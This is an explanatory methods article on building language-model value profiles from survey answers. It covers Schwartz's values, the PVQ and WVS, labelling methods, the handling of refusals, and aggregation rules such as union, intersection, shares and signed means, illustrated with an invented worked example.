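# Combining Survey Answers into One Value Profile per Language Model

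## Value surveys, labels and profiles

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. These models give advice and take sides on questions that have no correct answer, and researchers want to know which values their responses express. Many researchers use a method borrowed from social science. They ask the model a long list of survey questions, label each answer with the values it supports or opposes, and combine the labels into one summary, called the model's value profile.

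"Value" here means a pattern in a model's answers. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use such words for systematic response patterns and make no claim about feelings or beliefs behind them. Saying that a model values security means only that its answers regularly favour security.

One reason to want a single profile is comparison. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 human survey respondents in the same ten-dimensional space. Most of the models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Looking at the 242 underlying questions separately would not have shown this.

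Auditors have a narrower interest. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) worry about models that write a language fluently but judge by another culture's norms, which matters once a company uses one for hiring or customer service. Governments that fund their own "sovereign" models increasingly require checks of this kind. Didenko and colleagues scored twenty models on two cultural axes. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature (a setting for randomness) could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. These results suggest that comparing models is easier than measuring any one of them.

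A value profile might also help predict how a model will behave. This would be useful because people now turn to language models for emotional support and ethical advice, and companies use them to build chatbots for children. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) traces the hope for such predictions to psychology, where questionnaire profiles do predict what people do. The link needs separate evidence for models, because a model's stated values (those it endorses when asked) may differ from the values shown in its choices or free text.

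### From item to profile

An item is one survey question or scenario put to the model. An invented example is "Should a town install cameras in its park even though some residents object?"

A run is one asking of a survey item. Researchers often do several runs per item because a language model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so its answer may change between runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the likeliest word, some variation can remain. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. Libovický (2026) recommends dozens of runs per question in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. The paper tabulates 25 earlier studies,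 of which seven drew one answer per question and four drew a hundred.

Some runs produce nothing usable, for example because the model refuses or writes a paragraph where the researcher needed a number. Coverage is the share of items that yield a usable answer or label.

A value label records that an answer supports or opposes a named value. For example, a "yes" to the cameras question might get the label "supports security". Human annotators, a fixed scoring key or another language model can assign the labels. An aggregation rule then combines them into a value profile. The rule may simply list every value that at least one answer supports, or it may compute a weighted sum over hundreds of items. According to *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), studies often map each output of a model to ten value coordinates and average them, which makes the result easy to rank but sometimes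 hard to interpret.

### Schwartz's ten values

The ten coordinates come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and much of this work uses his theory's vocabulary. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz distinguishes ten values by the kind of goal each expresses.

| Value | Central goal | Place on the circle |
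|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
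| Conformity | Holding back from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The rows list the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, in the last row, is next to self-direction, in the first. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, so someone who pursues achievement will often pursue power as well. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when seeking novelty undermines old customs. Two axes summarize the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz found evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations.

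A person can hold values that are opposed on the circle. Security and self-direction lie far apart, for example, but most people care about both to some degree. According to Schwartz, an action is guided by the trade-off between the competing values it involves. The relative importance of those values therefore matters more than whether a person endorses any one of them, and an unordered list of values does not record relative importance.

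All of this evidence concerns people. Ye and colleagues treat it as unresolved whether a word such as "values" means the same thing when researchers apply it to a language model, a question they call construct equivalence. Other researchers use Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture or the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map instead of Schwartz's scheme, and Didenko and colleagues point out that scores from one framework do not translate into another.

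### The Portrait Values Questionnaire and the World Values Survey

Schwartz and his collaborators designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure the ten values directly. Each item is a short portrait of a person, such as one that begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". This portrait describes self-direction without naming it. Respondents rate how much the person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". According to the developmental study *Value incoherence precedes value change*, each value has three to six portraits in the common 40-item version, the PVQ-40. A value's score is the average of the ratings for its portraits.

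A well-known weakness of ratings is that some people call nearly everything important, while others keep to the middle of the scale. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, therefore insists on a correction. One option is centring, which subtracts a respondent's mean rating over all items from each rating, so that the scores show relative priority. A respondent who rates security 6 and averages 5.5 overall scores +0.5 for security, while one who rates it 5 and averages 3 scores +2, despite the lower raw rating.

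The PVQ needs little rewriting for a language model. Song and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Because the order of the options affects how models answer, they also gave the rating scale both from high to low and from low to high, and averaged the two ratings.

The World Values Survey (WVS) covers more topics. Research teams have carried it out in waves since 1981, in over 120 countries according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page. Interviewers ask about religion, politics, economics and social life and record each answer as a whole number, most often from 1 to 10. The survey appeals to people who study language models mainly because it comes with an enormous set of human answers. Some questions make no sense for a model, so Libovický dropped those about income, health and personal experience and changed phrases such as "your life" to "human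 life", which left 143 prompts. Zhang and colleagues used 242 items.

A WVS question typically records an attitude, so somebody has to decide which values stand behind the answer, a step the PVQ mostly avoids. Schwartz calls such inferences hazardous because several values can underlie the same opinion. He gives the example of a survey item about giving people more say in important government decisions. In nine of eleven samples, from seven countries, endorsing it went with self-direction and universalism. In the Israeli data, the strongest support came from people who emphasised conformity, security and tradition, perhaps because they detested the government's policies at the time. A fixed key that scored "yes" as support for self-direction would have mislabelled them. Schwartz warns that inferring values from attitudes requires asking a great many questions across many areas of life, then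 looking for an underlying consistency that may not be there. For the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey, he recommended a short version of the PVQ instead.

A newer type of item describes a situation and offers two courses of action. Didenko and colleagues write theirs so that both options are legitimate, so there is no answer key, and a model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side. Such items produce a choice instead of a rating like the PVQ's, but a researcher can label both in the same way.

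### Sets, vectors and rankings

The simplest profile is a set, such as {security, benevolence}, where each value is either included or not. A vector assigns a number to each value. Zhang and colleagues compute a ten-entry vector for each model in each of 625 background contexts. They keep the spread of these vectors rather than a single average, which they argue would discard the variation between a model's answers. A ranking orders the values from most to least favoured.

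Sorting a vector gives a ranking, and keeping only the top three values, without their order, gives a set. Neither step can be undone. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, the three top-ranked values are, in order, stimulation, achievement and conformity for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and achievement, stimulation and conformity for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models therefore have different rankings but the same set. A ranking doesn't show how large the gap between first and second place is. A set also doesn't distinguish a value that the model consistently opposes from one that no item tested, because both are absent from it.

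### Notation and a worked example

Let $m$ stand for a model, $i$ for an item, $r$ for a run and $v$ for a value. The signed label $\ell_{mirv}$ describes what the answer of model $m$ to item $i$ in run $r$ does for value $v$:

- $\ell_{mirv} = +1$ if the answer supports $v$,
- $\ell_{mirv} = -1$ if it opposes $v$,
- $\ell_{mirv} = 0$ if it has no bearing on $v$.

When the run gives no usable answer, Chetvergov and colleagues treat the label as missing rather than zero. This is sensible because failing to answer does not show that a model is neutral.

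One answer can have several labels. Schwartz observes that going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. An answer in favour of going to church could then be labelled +1 for each of the first four values, −1 for each of the next three, and 0 for the remaining three.

In the simpler worked example, one invented model answers ten items five times each. Every item concerns a single value, and every answer either supports or opposes that value, so there are fifty labels, with no zeros and none missing. With only one model, the index $m$ is unnecessary. Let $s_i$ be the number of runs in which the answer to item $i$ supports its value; the answer opposes it in the other $5 - s_i$ runs. Five human annotators also checked each item's labelling, and $a_i$ of them agreed with it. The park cameras item can serve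 as Sec-3.

| Item | Value | Supporting runs ($s_i$) | Opposing runs ($5 - s_i$) | Annotators who agreed, of five ($a_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-1 | Security | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Sec-2 | Security | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Sec-3 | Security | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Sec-4 | Security | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sec-5 | Security | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben-1 | Benevolence | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben-2 | Benevolence | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben-3 | Benevolence | 4 | 1 | 5 |
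| Dir-1 | Self-direction | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dir-2 | Self-direction | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The columns for runs and annotators measure different things. In Sec-1, the model's answer supports security in every run, but two of the five annotators doubted that the answer relates to security in the way the label indicates. In Sec-3, all five annotators accepted the label, but the model's answer varies between runs.

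That wavering is one kind of disagreement that a profile can hide. The model answers the same item differently in different runs, approving of the cameras three times and rejecting them twice. Real models do this too, even with randomness set low. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to pick an emoji for each tweet five times at a temperature of 0.2, and the answers were inconsistent for more than half of the tweets. Choosing an emoji is a matter of taste and very different from answering a value survey, so the result shows that such variation occurs but not how common it is in value items.

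A profile can also hide disagreement between items on the same value. Dir-1 and Dir-2 are both about self-direction, but the model's answers support the value in all five runs of Dir-1 and oppose it in all five runs of Dir-2. More runs would not reveal this disagreement, because the answers to each item are consistent across runs. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern when they recorded the probabilities that eight open models assigned to prewritten replies to everyday queries. The probabilities of replies tagged with the same value varied nearly as widely as those of replies grouped at random.

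## How an answer gets its value label

The worked example used answers that already had value labels, such as "supports security" for approving of the park cameras. Researchers assign these labels in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Does the label have a direction? | Several values per item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scoring key | A rating of a questionnaire item | A score for the value the item targets | Yes, the key sets it | Usually not |
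| Annotation by language models | The wording of an item and its answer options | A list of values for the item | Only if the instructions ask for one | Often |
| Human correlations | People's ratings of an item and their own value scores | A correlation with every value, and a tag where it is strong enough | Yes, the sign of the correlation | Yes |
| Free-text classifier | The answer itself | A category or score for each value | Only if the classifier looks for opposition | Usually |

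A scoring key, model annotation and human correlations all link a question to values in advance, and the model's answer then determines how much support those values receive. A classifier labels the answer itself, so it can detect a value that nobody expected the question to raise.

### Fixed scoring keys

Questionnaire designers write each item with one value in mind and publish a key showing which items belong together. A rating of one of the PVQ's self-direction portraits counts only toward the self-direction score. The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), which covers moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, works the same way. Each of its scores is the mean of six predetermined items, as Howard, Su and Fraser explain in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

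A higher rating always means more of the value here, but in the World Values Survey the direction varies by question. When the survey asks whether men make better political leaders than women, the answers are numbered from strong agreement to strong disagreement, so a high number supports equality. When it asks how proud people are of their nationality, 1 means very proud and 4 means not at all proud, so a high number counts against national loyalty. A key for such a survey therefore needs a sign for every item.

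Someone who rates a creative person "not like me at all" on the PVQ gives self-direction little importance but may not oppose it. To turn ratings into the +1 and −1 labels of the worked example, a researcher has to pick a cut-off, such as counting every rating above the respondent's own mean as support. Another cut-off would give different labels for the same ratings.

### Annotation by language models

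The WVS does not come with a mapping from its items to Schwartz's ten values, so Zhang and colleagues used five language models to create one: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each model listed the relevant values for every item in the survey. An item was labeled with each value that a majority of the five models listed, so it could have several labels.

The next step converts answers to numbers by spacing the options evenly from 0 to 1. For the question of how important friends are in one's life, "very important" scores 1.00, "rather important" 0.66, "not very important" 0.33 and "not at all important" 0.00. The score counts in full toward each value the item is labeled with. An item with three labels therefore has three times the influence on the profile of an item with one, and two values that share many items will rise and fall together however the model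 answers.

Zhang and colleagues applied this procedure to 23 closed and 83 open models. Every model answered the 242 items in 625 contexts, which makes 151,250 queries per model. The contexts combine four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. The procedure uses the probability of each answer option rather than a single answer per query. If a model chose "very important" with probability 0.6 and "rather important" with probability 0.4, its score for the friends item would be 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.864.

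#### Signed sums and unsigned means

The paper gives two formulas for combining these scores. Let $x_i$ be the score between 0 and 1 for item $i$. The main text describes a signed sum for the models, which in simplified form is

$$S_v = \sum_{i} w_{iv}\,x_i,$$

where the weight $w_{iv}$ is +1 if the item contributes positively to value $v$, −1 if it contributes negatively, and 0 if it has nothing to do with $v$. The appendix, which deals with the human respondents, uses a plain mean,

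$$M_v = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{i \in Q_v} x_i,$$

where $Q_v$ is the set of items labelled with $v$ and $n_v$ is their number. This formula has no signs.

If all the weights for a value are +1, the signed sum $S_v$ and the mean $M_v$ differ only in scale, because $S_v = n_v M_v$. If some weights are −1, they agree only after reversing the scores of the opposing items from $x_i$ to $1 - x_i$. With $n_v^-$ such items, the corrected mean is $(S_v + n_v^-)/n_v$, which contains the same information as the signed sum, unlike a mean without the reversal.

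The reported scores look like means, because a raw sum over many items would not normally stay between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues report, for example, that a prompt raised one model's power score from 0.44 to 0.85. The appendix may handle direction earlier, by always giving 1.00 to the option that favours the value. This works for an item with one label but fails when an item supports one value and opposes another. For example, agreeing with the invented statement "Children should obey their parents even when they disagree" supports conformity and opposes self-direction. The appendix gives each item a single score, which would raise both values if the item had both labels. With signed labels, agreement would raise conformity and lower self-direction.

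### Agreement between annotators

The friends item also shows a problem with the labels. All five annotators tagged it with stimulation and conformity, and Zhang and colleagues treat this unanimity as a sign of high confidence. But stimulation is about excitement and novelty, which have little to do with caring about one's friends. Caring about friends seems much closer to benevolence, which the example does not list. Stimulation and conformity are also an odd pair, since they lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

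Unanimity shows that five models respond to the same instructions in the same way. They learned from overlapping text, so they may well share a misreading. The study also profiles four of the five, which makes them a poor outside check.

If this is a mistake, it could inflate the stimulation scores, because most models will probably answer that friends are important, and each one that does gains stimulation points. Stimulation is the top value for nine of the twelve closed models in the paper's main results. One doubtful item is unlikely to explain this by itself, but similar misreadings among the other 241 items could.

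Howard and colleagues tested labels of this kind with a jury of three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) that read 239 WVS items. For each item, each juror chose one of six moral concerns or "none", and marked whether higher answers endorse or oppose the concern. They kept the 88 items for which at least two jurors chose the same concern. A majority voted "none" on another 147, and the remaining four had no majority.

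The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and for the three jurors it was 0.70.

The three researchers then labelled 40 of the items themselves without knowing the jury's choices. Their kappas with the jury were 0.71, 0.74 and 0.54, and the Fleiss' kappa among the three was 0.65, so the jury agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another. When a researcher and the jury chose the same concern, they also agreed on the sign at least 92% of the time.

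Howard and colleagues checked the labels against an outside questionnaire, the MFQ-2. They used the 88 labelled items to score the people of 15 countries, then compared the countries' ranking with their ranking on the MFQ-2. On a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), the correlation was 0.90 for authority, 0.88 for sanctity and 0.84 for loyalty. It was negative for the other three concerns, at −0.18 for proportionality, −0.29 for equality and −0.48 for care. This means that countries that ranked high on care by the jury's labels tended to rank low on care in the MFQ-2.

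Some of the items labelled "care" concern charity and the environment, which may not be what the MFQ-2 means by care. The problem could come from the choice of items or from a real difference between the two concepts. The researchers dropped all three scores. Good agreement had not revealed the problem, and Zhang and colleagues rely only on agreement to support their labels.

### Tags from human correlations

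*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) labels a text by what kind of person agrees with it, rather than by asking anyone which value it expresses.

The researchers started with 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice columnist or a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each, giving 520 question-response pairs. For each pair, an average of 46 people answered "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" on the PVQ's six-point scale. All 681 raters also filled in a 21-item version of the PVQ.

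For each pair and each of the ten values, the researchers then calculated the rank correlation between people's ratings of the response and the same people's scores for the value. For example, a response gets a security tag if people who care more about security tend to agree with it more. The correlation had to be above 0.30 or below -0.30 and statistically significant at the 5% level. Of the 5,200 combinations, 549 met both criteria.

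A response can have several tags, each positive or negative. A negative tag means that people who hold the value tend to reject the response. The 549 include both positive and negative tags. To profile a model, Han and colleagues keep the items whose correlation with a value is at least 0.30, which, read literally, leaves only the positive tags. They ask the model the same question that the human raters answered, average its ratings for each value, and centre the result.

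The cut-off is lenient for so many comparisons. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond ±0.30 occurs by chance about 4% of the time. Even if no response were related to any value, more than 200 of the 5,200 combinations would pass, so a sizeable share of the 549 tags may be accidental.

Still, the method is useful for testing other labels. Han and colleagues applied it to samples from two older datasets, ValueNet (labelled by people) and FULCRA (labelled by language models). Only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items matched their original labels. When GPT-4o wrote responses meant to express a chosen value, only 11.25% of them correlated with that value.

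The researchers attribute the mismatch in the older datasets to annotators' biases and stereotypes, which may be too harsh. If nearly everyone agrees with a kind remark, the ratings hardly vary, so they cannot correlate with benevolence, however plainly the remark expresses it. The correlation identifies statements that divide people according to their values, whereas an annotator judges what a statement is about. A low match between the two therefore doesn't prove that the annotators were wrong.

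The two approaches may lead to different conclusions about what models favour. On Value Portrait, most of the 44 models tested scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction, while stimulation scores were roughly neutral. This contrasts with Zhang and colleagues' results, but the studies also used different items and models, so the labels are only one possible reason.

### Classifiers for free text

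Early tools for finding values in text counted words from a fixed list. They handled context badly, since a post that mocks tradition may contain the same words as a post that praises it. A language model can take the whole passage into account.

A classifier that assigns signed labels must decide whether a passage bears on a value and, if so, whether it supports or opposes that value. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system by Borenstein and others that does this for Reddit posts. The system detected a strongly negative stance towards conformity in a forum for abolishing the monarchy. A classifier can also split a long answer into short statements, label each one and average the labels.

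Other systems measure only how strongly a text expresses a value. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* uses an autograder (a language model that marks other models' answers) to score each answer for two values from a list of 3,302, which includes "dramatic craft" and "copyright respect". When the lowest possible score is "not expressed", an answer that argues against a value gets the same score as one that doesn't address it.

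Free text is harder to label than survey items. In the main part of their study, Howard and colleagues asked models that can process images to list the values of people in photographs, and had GPT-5.4 assign each listed value to a moral concern. The three researchers' agreement with GPT-5.4 on a sample of 50 had kappas of 0.42, 0.53 and 0.63. The researchers agreed with one another no better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46.

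Epstein and colleagues ran a much larger test. They collected 32,370 sets of ratings from 1,079 people, who judged how strongly 5,211 social media posts expressed 19 values from a refined version of Schwartz's theory. People agreed little with each other, and even less with an off-the-shelf language model. For example, one post made the point that not all disabilities are visible. Its raters all agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some reasonably read it as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers.

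The researchers then trained a model to predict each person's labels from a small number of that person's earlier ratings. Its predictions matched a person's ratings better than another person's ratings did, with a 66% higher rank correlation. They also beat the consensus of the other raters by 28%. So at least some of the disagreement comes from consistent differences in what people count as an expression of humility. A majority label removes these differences, so a profile built on majority labels reflects the most common reading of each answer.

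### Refusals, neutral answers and unparsed text

Some responses, such as "I don't know" and "I prefer not to answer", provide no basis for a value label. Zhang and colleagues exclude them from the calculation. Coding them as zero instead gives quite different results.

Suppose that the two runs opposing the park cameras in Sec-3 had been refusals. The three supporting runs stay the same, but the average label depends on what happens to the other two:

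| The other two runs | Average label for Sec-3 |
|---|---|
| Oppose security (−1 each) | 0.2 |
| Refusals coded as 0 | 0.6 |
| Refusals left out | 1.0 |

On a scale centred on zero, coding a refusal as zero pulls the average towards the middle. The effect is worse on a scale from 0 to 1, where zero means complete rejection. A model that called friends "very important" three times and refused twice would score 0.6, the same as if it had answered "not at all important" instead of refusing.

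Leaving refusals out avoids this but assumes that the missing answers would have resembled the others. They might not, since a model may refuse mainly on contentious topics. A report should therefore give the average of 1.0 together with its coverage, which here is three runs out of five. In an extreme case, Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the questions that Howard and colleagues asked about the people in the photographs, and they analysed it separately from the other models.

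A neutral answer differs from a refusal because the model did respond. It scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0 on a scale from −1 to +1. On the second scale, a refusal coded as zero and an answer with no bearing on the value get the same score as a neutral answer, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to record the reason for each zero. The PVQ and the friends question avoid this problem because they have an even number of options and therefore no midpoint.

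Answers unrelated to a value can still lower its score because they count in the denominator. Howard and colleagues divide the number of listed values that belong to a moral concern by the length of the whole list, including entries labelled "none". If a list has two entries for authority, one for care and one that is not a value, authority gets 50%. Without that last entry, it would get 67%.

Before any of this, software has to recognise refusals. Howard and colleagues had asked for lists separated by commas, so they pulled out every response without a comma and collected its opening words. They read all openings that occurred at least five times and marked the clear refusals. They checked these by hand because a valid answer that names a single value has no comma either. They also searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

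### How a labelling error spreads

A wrong label distorts the data before any rule combines the answers. Repeating the item does not correct the error, because every run gets the same wrong label.

In the worked example, two of the five annotators doubted the labels of Sec-1, Sec-2 and Dir-2. In one hypothetical case, the doubters are right about Sec-1 and Sec-2, and neither item concerns security. In a separate case, the label of Dir-2 has the wrong sign, so the five answers that seemed to oppose self-direction actually support it. The share of runs supporting each value changes as follows.

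| Value | Original labels | Sec-1 and Sec-2 removed | Dir-2 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 16 of 25 (64%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| Benevolence | 12 of 15 (80%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Self-direction | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The model's answers are identical in all three columns. Removing two items moves security from second place to last and takes it below half, so a majority rule over runs would drop it. Reversing one item moves self-direction from last place to first. A weighted average would make either error larger or smaller, depending on the weights of the affected items.

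Union is less sensitive here, since every value has at least one supporting run in each column. But if a value has only one item and that item is mislabeled, a single answer puts the value in the profile.

Averaging over many items reduces independent errors but does not remove a misreading that annotators share. If annotators regularly mistake friendship for stimulation, every item about friends pushes the stimulation score in the same direction, and adding more of them only makes the wrong score look more precise.

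## Union and counting

The simplest way to combine labels is union, which puts a value in the profile if at least one answer supports it. In the notation of the worked example, the set of supported values is

$$U^+ = \{v : \ell_{irv} = +1 \text{ for at least one item } i \text{ and run } r\}.$$

Replacing +1 with −1 gives $U^-$, the set of values that at least one answer opposes.

In the worked example, security, benevolence and self-direction belong to both $U^+$ and $U^-$, because at least one answer supports each value and at least one opposes it. A researcher who published only one of these sets would describe the model as supporting all three values ($U^+$) or opposing all three ($U^-$).

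Publishing both sets shows that the answers conflict, but not how much. Benevolence would appear in both sets whether 14 of its 15 answers supported it or only one did. Union also treats weak agreement the same as strong agreement.

Union is still the right rule for finding every value a model ever expresses. For example, someone testing a children's chatbot may want to know whether it ever argues against a child's safety. An average over fifty runs could hide a single such answer.

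Union also preserves labels that are rare or easy to miss. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) compares ways of combining the labels that several people gave to the same audio files. Under union, the most common label, "adults talking", applied to 3,168 files, and the rarest, "announcement jingle", to 116. A majority vote cut these numbers to 2,401 (76% of the union count) and 8 (7%). Some of the lost labels were probably correct, because a method that estimates each annotator's reliability also kept more labels than the majority vote in every category. A majority vote could likewise remove a value from a profile if only one annotator in five notices it. However, union also keeps labels that a single annotator applied by mistake.

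### Union grows with the survey

Suppose that a model never supports tradition, but the labelling process wrongly adds "supports tradition" to a share $p$ of its answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that tradition enters the union after $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Number of answers | 1% of answers mislabelled | 5% of answers mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 25 | 22% | 72% |
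| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 242 | 91% | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses the number of World Values Survey items in the study by Zhang and colleagues. With that many items, even a 1% error rate would put almost any value in the profile.

If each of 25 answers has a 5% chance of being wrongly labelled as supporting each of ten values, a model that supports none of these values would appear to support about seven on average. Keeping the chance of a false entry below 5% for a single value would require an error rate of about 0.2%, or one answer in 500. Value labelling is unlikely to be that accurate, given how often annotators disagree.

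The formula overstates the risk of a false entry if the same error recurs in every run of an item. Five runs of ten items then give ten chances for a false entry instead of fifty, so the risk at a 5% error rate is 40% rather than 92%.

Correct labels cause a similar problem. If a model really supports tradition in 2% of its answers, the value has an 18% chance of entering the union after 10 answers and a 64% chance after 50. Two identical models could therefore get different profiles just because one answered a longer survey. A model that refuses many questions will also tend to have a smaller union, which could look like a narrower set of values. Unions are comparable only when the models answered the same items, with the same number of runs and similar coverage.

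### Intersection

Intersection, the opposite rule, keeps a value only if every usable answer that bears on it supports it. In the worked example, intersection keeps no values, because each has at least one opposing answer.

As a survey gets longer, the union grows but the intersection shrinks. A value that a model supports in 95% of its answers has a 60% chance of remaining in the intersection after 10 answers and only a 28% chance after 25. An empty intersection may therefore mean that the model is inconsistent, or just that the survey was long.

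Researchers can also apply one rule to the runs of each item and the other to the items, and the order matters:

- **Every run of at least one item.** This gives {security, self-direction}. Benevolence drops out because each of its items has one opposing run, even though it has the highest share of supporting answers.
- **At least one run of every item.** This gives {security, benevolence}. Self-direction drops out because no run of Dir-2 supports it.

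The same choice arises when several annotators label one answer. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied which cultural values image generators' pictures expressed when the prompts were neutral, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. Three language models that can process images judged each picture on six pairs of opposites from Hofstede, including individualism against collectivism.

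The judges differed in how readily they found support for a value. In the study's main evaluation method, Muse Spark 1.3 found it in 30.7% of its judgments and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 13.2%. A union of the judges would therefore find support in at least 30.7% of cases, and an intersection in at most 13.2%. Either rule gives a single unusual judge a lot of influence.

Lyu and colleagues normally required two of the three judges to agree, but also recomputed the profiles under union and intersection. On four of the six pairs, every generator leaned the same way under all three rules. For individualism versus collectivism, intersection, which requires all three judges to agree, reduced the share of pictures with a usable label from 73.0% to 36.3%, and GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 switched from leaning towards individualism to leaning towards collectivism.

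### Counts, shares and net scores

Counting keeps the frequencies that union discards. Let $c_v^+$ be the number of answers that support value $v$ and $c_v^-$ the number that oppose it. The raw count is simply $c_v^+$. The share and the net score are

$$\text{share}_v = \frac{c_v^+}{c_v^+ + c_v^-}, \qquad \text{net}_v = \frac{c_v^+ - c_v^-}{c_v^+ + c_v^-}.$$

The share runs from 0 to 1 and the net score from −1 to +1. They contain the same information, because the net score is twice the share minus one, but the net score makes it easier to see whether support or opposition is ahead.

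| Value | Supporting answers | Opposing answers | Share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 16 | 9 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Benevolence | 12 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Raw counts partly measure what the survey's designers chose to ask about. The survey has five items on security, three on benevolence and two on self-direction, so the most answers that could support each value are 25, 15 and 10. As a result, security has the highest count, although benevolence has the highest share of its possible answers. Even if every answer about self-direction supported it, its count of 10 would still be below benevolence's 12.

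The signed sum of Zhang and colleagues has the same weakness. Dividing by the number of answers that are relevant to the value corrects for it in both cases.

A report should give the denominator of each percentage, because a percentage alone is ambiguous. The 16 answers that support security are 64% of the 25 answers about security, 48% of the 33 supporting answers in the whole survey, and 32% of all 50 answers. Only the 64% corrects for the number of security items. The other two percentages would rise if the survey included more security items, even if the model's answers followed the same pattern.

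The denominator also shows roughly how fragile a share is. If the researcher adds one more item for each value and all five runs support it, security's share rises from 64% to 70%, while self-direction's rises from 50% to 67%. Shares correct for unequal numbers of items, but a value with two items is still measured less well than one with five.

A net score of zero is also ambiguous. Self-direction scores zero because five answers support it and five oppose it. It would also score zero if every answer were neutral and the researcher counted neutral answers in the denominator.

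### Frequency and direction in a signed mean

In the worked example, every answer bears on exactly one value. Free text is different, because most answers have no bearing on most values. A common summary is the signed mean, which averages the labels +1, 0 and −1 over all $N$ answers. It is the product of two quantities:

$$\frac{c_v^+ - c_v^-}{N} = \underbrace{\frac{c_v^+ + c_v^-}{N}}_{\text{detection}} \times \underbrace{\frac{c_v^+ - c_v^-}{c_v^+ + c_v^-}}_{\text{valence}}.$$

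Detection is how often the value comes up, and valence is the net support for it when it does. For security in the worked example, detection is 25/50 and valence is 0.28, so the signed mean, their product, is 0.14. A value that came up half as often with twice the valence would have the same signed mean.

Chetvergov and colleagues, who compare ratings, choices and free text from the same models, publish both parts for the free-text answers. Six of their ten values show how much the mean can hide:

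| Value | Signed mean | Detection | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.151 | 16.1% | 0.89 |
| Achievement | 0.134 | 20.6% | 0.66 |
| Self-direction | 0.090 | 28.5% | 0.30 |
| Hedonism | 0.044 | 7.1% | 0.52 |
| Universalism | 0.043 | 4.5% | 0.96 |
| Power | −0.0001 | 6.8% | −0.03 |

The products don't match the signed means exactly, probably because the figures summarise 34 model configurations and each column was summarised separately.

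A different one of the ten values ranks first in each column. Benevolence has the highest mean, self-direction comes up most often, and universalism has the most favourable valence. Self-direction ranks only fifth by mean because the answers that bring it up are divided between support and opposition. If every label were +1 or −1, a valence of 0.30 would correspond to about 65% support and 35% opposition.

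Hedonism and universalism have almost the same mean for different reasons. Hedonism comes up more often but with mixed support, while universalism comes up rarely and is nearly always supported. Power also comes up more often than universalism, but its mean is close to zero because support and opposition cancel out.

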